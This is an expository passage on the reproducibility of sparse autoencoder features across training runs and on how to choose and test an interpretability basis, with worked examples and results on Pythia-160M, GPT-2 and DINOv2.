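In the experiments, they changed a standard SAE in three steps. First they allowed negative latents, so that one direction can represent both a concept and its opposite. Then they added a penalty that enforces the condition on the dictionary, and finally an encoder that refines its latents over five steps. They compared training runs by the average cosine similarity of matched directions and by the overlap between the sets of active latents, measured by intersection over union:

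| SAE | Synthetic data: directions | Synthetic data: active latents | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative latents allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the penalty and the new encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The synthetic activations came from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. In the second row, the directions nearly matched between runs but the active latents overlapped by less than half, which confirms that stable directions are not enough. A slower search for the best latents with the same dictionaries raised the overlap to 0.914, so the encoder caused most of the disagreement. With the new encoder, the runs agreed almost perfectly.

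On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the new encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. The penalty also reduced agreement on Pythia, though it raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585 on DINOv2, an image model. Allowing negative latents helped Pythia most. Each activation used 40 latents, so the most stable version's overlap of 0.631 means that two runs typically shared about 31 of them, compared with about 23 for the standard SAE. An attribution based on one run of that version would therefore credit about nine latents with no active counterpart in the other.

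## Choosing and testing a basis when the true factors are unknown

When two training runs give different results, as they did on Pythia-160M, nothing in either run shows which one is right. Without the true factors, one has to decide what the explanation is for, choose a basis that suits that purpose, and then try to show that the basis is wrong. It is best to set aside test data and fix the passing scores at the start, because a basis chosen for its score on a test will look better on that test than it should.

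### Factors of the data or variables of the model

An explanation can refer to factors of the data, such as an object's colour, or to variables that the model computes. These can differ even for a simple classifier. Suppose images show a circle, a square or a triangle in red, green or blue, with all nine combinations equally common, and a classifier outputs 1 for a blue square and 0 for anything else. The factors of the data are colour and shape, but the classifier's last hidden layer may contain only one relevant variable, which is whether the image shows a blue square.

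The average output is 1/9. Knowing only that the object is blue, or only that it is square, raises the expected output to 1/3. For a blue square, the Shapley values of colour and shape are therefore 4/9 each. The hidden layer's single variable receives all 8/9. Both explanations are correct, but no change to this layer could alter the colour while keeping the shape, because the layer no longer stores them separately.

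Factors of the data suit people who will act on the input, such as a loan applicant or a biologist planning an experiment, while variables of the model are more useful for debugging, editing or monitoring the network.

A method can do better at recovering variables of the model than factors of the data, or the reverse. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies a strict SAE, whose directions must be weighted averages of real activations or of cluster centres, and a relaxed version that allows small departures. One test measures how closely the learned directions align with a classifier's own class directions, which are variables of the model. Another checks whether single latents detect each object in collages of four, and these objects are factors of the data. On a vision transformer, the relaxed version aligned much better with the class directions, scoring 0.50 compared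 with 0.37 for the strict version. On the collages, the two were about equally accurate, at 95.9 per cent for the relaxed version and 96.2 per cent for the strict one.

### Choosing the layer, the units and the constraint

If the basis is meant to recover factors of the data, the layer has to be early enough to still contain them. A classifier may discard an object's position while computing its class scores, and no basis for a later layer can recover it. If the basis is meant to recover variables of the model, everything relevant to the output should pass through the layer, as it does through a language model's residual stream. Otherwise, an intervention on the layer may miss information that reaches the output by another route.

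Later layers have a simpler relation to the output, but in the last layer, a basis with one direction per class can reproduce every score without explaining how the network computed it. Depth also affects how reproducible a basis is. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that SAE directions generally became more reproducible with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, though not always in Pythia. Comparisons between methods should therefore use the same layer.

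The next choice is the number of units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, show on GPT-2 Small that both small and large dictionaries have problems. They added latents from a 1,536-latent SAE to a 768-latent one. Latents without a close counterpart in the smaller SAE, such as one that responds to the phrase "make sure", mostly reduced its reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had missed something.

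A second SAE, trained on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents, broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Sparsity encourages latents that combine concepts, because representing a blue square with one latent activates fewer latents than using separate ones for "blue" and "square". However, the second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the large SAE's latents are not just sums of these parts.

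*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic data with known directions to measure the effect of having the wrong number of units. The score was the average absolute cosine between directions matched one to one. With 160 units for 80 true directions, the average match to the true directions was 0.95, but the match between training runs was only 0.77, because several units could represent the same true direction and the selection differed between runs. With 80 units for 800 true directions, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60. Low agreement between runs can therefore mean either too many units or too few.

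Song and colleagues also recommend using agreement to choose how many latents may be active at once, since reconstruction keeps improving as this number rises. But agreement should not be the only criterion, because it can favour a worse reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 80 on GPT-2, the variance explained rose from 86 to 90 per cent, but the share of directions that almost never reappeared in other runs also rose, from 5 to 12 per cent. A reasonable procedure is to set the largest reconstruction error the purpose allows, then choose the most reproducible basis within that limit.

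A unit can start as a single direction. It should become a larger subspace if its values are mutually exclusive, as with the identity of the previous token, or if different runs produce the same subspace but different axes within it.

The constraint depends on what the user needs to do:

| Purpose | Constraint | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vary one factor while keeping inputs plausible | independence | any combination of values can occur |
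| Find the evidence for a class | relevance | it leaves out variation that does not affect the output |
| Describe what one input contains | sparsity | there are only a few active units to inspect |
| Recover the causes of the data | independence plus time order, environments or paired examples | independence alone has many solutions |

### What the tests can refute

Fitting a basis guarantees some of its properties. For example, an SAE trained for sparsity will be sparse, so its sparsity is not evidence that its latents are meaningful. The most informative tests measure a property that the training objective did not include, and compare the result with that of a simple alternative, such as a random rotation.

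| Test | A failure refutes the claim that | A pass does not establish that |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and conservation | the units account for the activation and the output | the units are meaningful |
| Dependence on held-out data | the units are independent | no weak or complicated dependence remains |
| Agreement between runs | the data and the method determine the units | the units are correct |
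| Changing one unit | the unit has the stated effect on the output | the unit acts separately from the others |
| Planted factors | the method can recover factors of that kind | the real factors are of that kind |
| User study | the explanations help people with the task | the explanations are accurate |

Reconstruction error on held-out data measures how much of the activation is missing, but two errors of the same size can affect the output very differently. One should therefore also run the network on the reconstruction and report the attribution assigned to the residual. Both checks are easy to pass, since every rotation reconstructs the activation exactly and conserves the total attribution.

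Even random directions can reconstruct a layer's activations fairly well. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on a layer of DINOv2, and these SAEs left 10.5 per cent of the variance unexplained. SAEs whose directions stayed at their random starting values left 18.5 per cent unexplained, although they used about twice as many latents at a time.

One way to test for dependence is to estimate the mutual information between two units on held-out data, then estimate it again after shuffling one unit's values across examples. Repeating the shuffle 100 times shows how large an estimate can be by chance. If the real estimate is 0.06 nats and no shuffled one exceeds 0.02, the units are dependent. With 20 units there are 190 pairs, so even if all the units were independent, a threshold with a 1 per cent false positive rate per pair would flag about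 two pairs. Comparing the largest real estimate with the largest estimate from each shuffle of all the units avoids this problem.

Checking pairs of variables would still miss the dependence among the three coins described earlier. A discriminator like FactorVAE's can detect it. On the coins, the best possible discriminator is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for independent variables. A discriminator that does no better than chance may be too weak to detect a dependence, so it needs to be tested on data with a known dependence added, as in the earlier control.

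### Agreement between runs

The simplest check of stability is to retrain with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the latents of such runs one to one, separately using the encoder vectors, which determine when latents respond, and the decoder vectors, which are the directions themselves. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

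By this measure, two runs on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 latents, and two on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of about 131,000. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had good explanations, so a latent can be easy to interpret without being reproducible.

Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with high agreement used smaller SAEs and a different way of enforcing sparsity. Latents that collapsed during training can also distort the comparison, so *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) excludes latents whose encoder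 and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less.

Matching single directions can also hide agreement on a larger unit. Suppose that two runs each return three directions. One pair matches with a cosine of 0.98, but the other two pairs match at only 0.71. Let run A's last two directions be a₂ and a₃, which are orthogonal and have length 1, and let run B's be

b₂ = (a₂ + a₃)/√2 and b₃ = (a₂ − a₃)/√2.

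The cosines between the two pairs form a matrix with rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Its singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two planes. Both equal 1, so the two runs give the same plane and differ only in how the axes are rotated within it.

Now suppose that, along a₂ and a₃, an activation has coordinates (4, 2) and the context vector has coordinates (1, −1). Run A attributes 4 and −2 to its two directions, whereas run B attributes 0 and 2. In both runs, the attributions for the plane sum to 2. Because the plane is stable across runs but its axes are not, the explanation should report a single score of 2 for the plane. The direction that matched at 0.98 can keep its own score, but it is worth checking that its attributions also agree, because its two versions still differ by 11 degrees.

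A cosine of 0.71 just passes the 0.7 threshold that Paulo and Belrose use. If we ignore signs, any two orthogonal axes in a plane match any other orthogonal pair in that plane with cosines of about 0.71 or higher. Counting matches above 0.7 therefore cannot detect instability caused by axes rotating within a plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that real SAEs behave somewhat like this. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and looked for each direction of one run in the other 95, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52 per cent of directions reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. Masking the unstable directions harmed next-word prediction much less than masking stable ones, even though only a quarter as many stable directions were masked.

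Gerasimov and colleagues created synthetic data with 100 true directions in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in one plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. On GPT-2, the subspace fitted to one run's unstable directions also fitted those of other runs well. But these directions had an effective dimension of roughly 460 out of 768, and two random subspaces of that size overlap by about 60 per cent on average, compared with only 0.3 per cent for two random planes. The GPT-2 result is therefore weaker evidence than an exact match between two planes would be. The researchers do not claim that every unstable direction is unstable because it shares a subspace with others.

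### Could the runs have disagreed?

Agreement between runs is informative only if the runs could have disagreed. Fel and colleagues reported an average cosine of 0.93 between matched directions for their relaxed archetypal SAE on DINOv2, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest latents. Its reconstruction was almost as good as the TopK SAE's. In a reply titled *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out that every run of the archetypal SAE had started from the same directions, which came from clustering the data.

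They gave archetypal SAEs different random starts on Pythia-160M and measured the average distance (1 minus the cosine) between each direction and its nearest counterpart. Over 50 million tokens, this distance fell from 0.88 to 0.35, whereas for ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17. On images, TopK SAEs that started from the clusters agreed better than the archetypal ones (average distance 0.07 versus 0.24). These experiments cover one class of images and one layer of one language model, so the archetypal constraint may still help elsewhere. But the original comparison cannot separate the constraint's effect from that of the shared start.

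Brzozowski and Chung also found that cosines can exaggerate agreement when activations have a large common component. On Pythia, the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36, but it fell to 0.002 when they subtracted the mean activation first.

Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed but gave every run the same data in the same order, so their results measure only the effect of the starting weights. Fitting the basis separately to two halves of the data would also test the effect of the data sample. All the patches of an image, or all the tokens of a document, should go in the same half, because they are too similar to count as independent samples.

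### Changing one unit at a time

Two latents can have the same direction but respond to different inputs, so Li compared their effects instead. The test removes a latent from the activation and records the change δ in the network's output, then does the same with the matching latent from another run to get δ′. The error is

‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖²,

with the numerator and denominator each summed over many images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A second change that points the same way but is only half as large would just pass.

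Between 12 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches, so the passes were not accidental. Many pairs still failed, so a conclusion about one latent often does not carry over to its match in another run.

A cheaper version compares what the two latents add to the layer itself. For directions of length 1, the error is

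1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the cosine between the latents' values across inputs, and r is the ratio of the sizes of those values. If the values agree perfectly, the direction that matched at 0.98 has an error of 0.04 and passes, while one that matches at 0.71 has an error of 0.58 and fails. If the values of the first pair agree only to ρ = 0.7, its error rises to 0.63, and it fails as well. On the first set of test images, this version gave the wrong answer for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs, although Li added it after scoring the main comparisons.

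Interventions should also test a unit's proposed meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends checking whether removing the unit removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the expected behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. A unit can fail the first check and still matter. For example, with max(z₁, z₂) at (1, 1), setting either variable to zero changes nothing because the other keeps the maximum at 1. An intervention can also create an effect of its own by producing an unnatural activation, as subspace patching showed.

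Even independent factors may not have separate effects on the output. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the model computes f = z₁z₂. At (1, 1), the output is 1. The expected output is 0 before either factor is known, and it stays 0 when only one is known, because the other is still equally likely to have either sign. Learning the second factor raises it to 1. Shapley values average each factor's contribution over both orders, so each factor gets 0.5.

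The average of the two factors also outputs 1 at (1, 1) and has the same Shapley values, but it behaves very differently:

| At (1, 1) | z₁z₂ | (z₁ + z₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output when only one factor is known | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Change in output from flipping one factor | −2 | −1 |
| Change in output from flipping both | 0 | −2 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0 |

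The interaction is the joint contribution minus the two separate ones. An explanation of the product should report the interaction, because "0.5 each" suggests two separate effects. Finding interactions requires changing units in pairs as well as individually, and 12 units form 66 pairs.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees removes the interaction, as it did for x₁x₂, but the new coordinates u and v are dependent because, for each input, exactly one of them is zero. Their mutual information is 0.69 nats. For this model, no rotation gives both independent factors and separate effects.

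### Planting factors

Researchers can test a method by planting factors they control and checking whether the method finds them. In one synthetic test, Song and colleagues used 16 true directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered the directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. But the researchers had set the TopK SAEs to use the correct numbers of directions and active latents, which are unknown for a real network.

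Fel and colleagues' test on collages is closer to real use because the images pass through a trained network. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs detected objects with about 95 per cent accuracy, and TopK SAEs with 81 per cent. However, each collage contained only four objects from a set of 9 to 20. If all objects are equally common, a detector that always reports an object as absent is right between 56 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the set. The 81 per cent is therefore less impressive than it looks, and a score that counts missed objects and false alarms equally would be more informative.

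Planting factors in the real data is better still, for example by adding a small mark to some photographs. The mark should vary in strength, frequency and correlation with existing factors until the method stops finding it, which gives a rough limit on what the method can detect. With several planted factors, the DCI score can also measure how much the method mixes them.

A factor planted in the data, such as a mark, is a variable of the model only if the network uses it. To test whether a method finds such variables, one can train the network on labels that depend on the mark and confirm that removing the mark changes the output. If the method then fails to find the mark, that counts against using it to look for similar shortcuts. A method that succeeds may still miss shortcuts that take a different form.

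### Studies with users

A user study should measure how well people do the task that the explanation is for, such as predicting what the model will do with an edited input or finding a shortcut it relies on. Asking whether an explanation seems clear is not enough, because people may find patterns in meaningless units, as automatic methods can. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic explanations of the latents could still score highly, although few latents reappeared between runs.

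Researchers should therefore randomly assign participants to see either the learned basis or a control, such as a random rotation with the same number of units and the same display. A third group that sees only the input and output would show whether explanations help at all. The test cases should include some of the model's mistakes, because a user who simply trusts the model will do well whenever it is right.

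Small studies can easily miss a difference between two bases. A study needs about 240 independent answers to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 59 per cent accuracy from guessing between two options, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. To distinguish 59 from 65 per cent between two groups, it needs about 1,000 in each. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so a study that collects several per person needs more.

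Language models can do some of this work more cheaply. Song and colleagues had one rate the similarity of matched latents' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. This shows that similar directions tend to have similar descriptions, but not that the descriptions help people make better decisions.

### One correct basis, or one for each purpose?

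Researchers disagree about what the differences between runs imply. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model really uses. Leask and colleagues looked for canonical units, which are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They found that no single SAE size provides them and advise choosing the size by task, but they leave open whether canonical units exist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also recommends presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

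Song and colleagues consider this too pessimistic. With well-chosen settings, their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between runs. They accept that perfect agreement is unlikely on real data, but argue that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable, and that claims about safety or causation require that stability.

Their result conflicts less than it first appears with the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found. Song and colleagues used SAEs half the size on a different part of the network, and selected the settings that gave the highest agreement. Their average of 0.80 also includes many poor matches, with about 17 per cent of pairs having a cosine below 0.58. The average ranged from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. The low agreement on rare latents matters for safety work, where a rare feature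 may be the one people most need to find.

Neither side's evidence settles whether a correct basis exists. Training runs may disagree because many bases are equally good or because each run stops at a different imperfect one, and they may agree because they share a bias. The question also seems incomplete until someone specifies what the basis is for. For the blue-square classifier, colour and shape are the correct factors of the data, but the last layer has only one relevant variable, so no single basis is correct for both.

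Deciding what a basis is for makes it easier to tell which one is right, but does not always settle the choice. A dataset was generated by particular factors, even if no method can recover them from the data alone. When the basis is meant to capture the model's own variables, interventions can rule out many candidates and still leave several that predict the effects equally well. If the remaining bases divide a prediction differently, the explanation should either report only the parts on which they agree, such as the total for a stable plane, or give each division separately.
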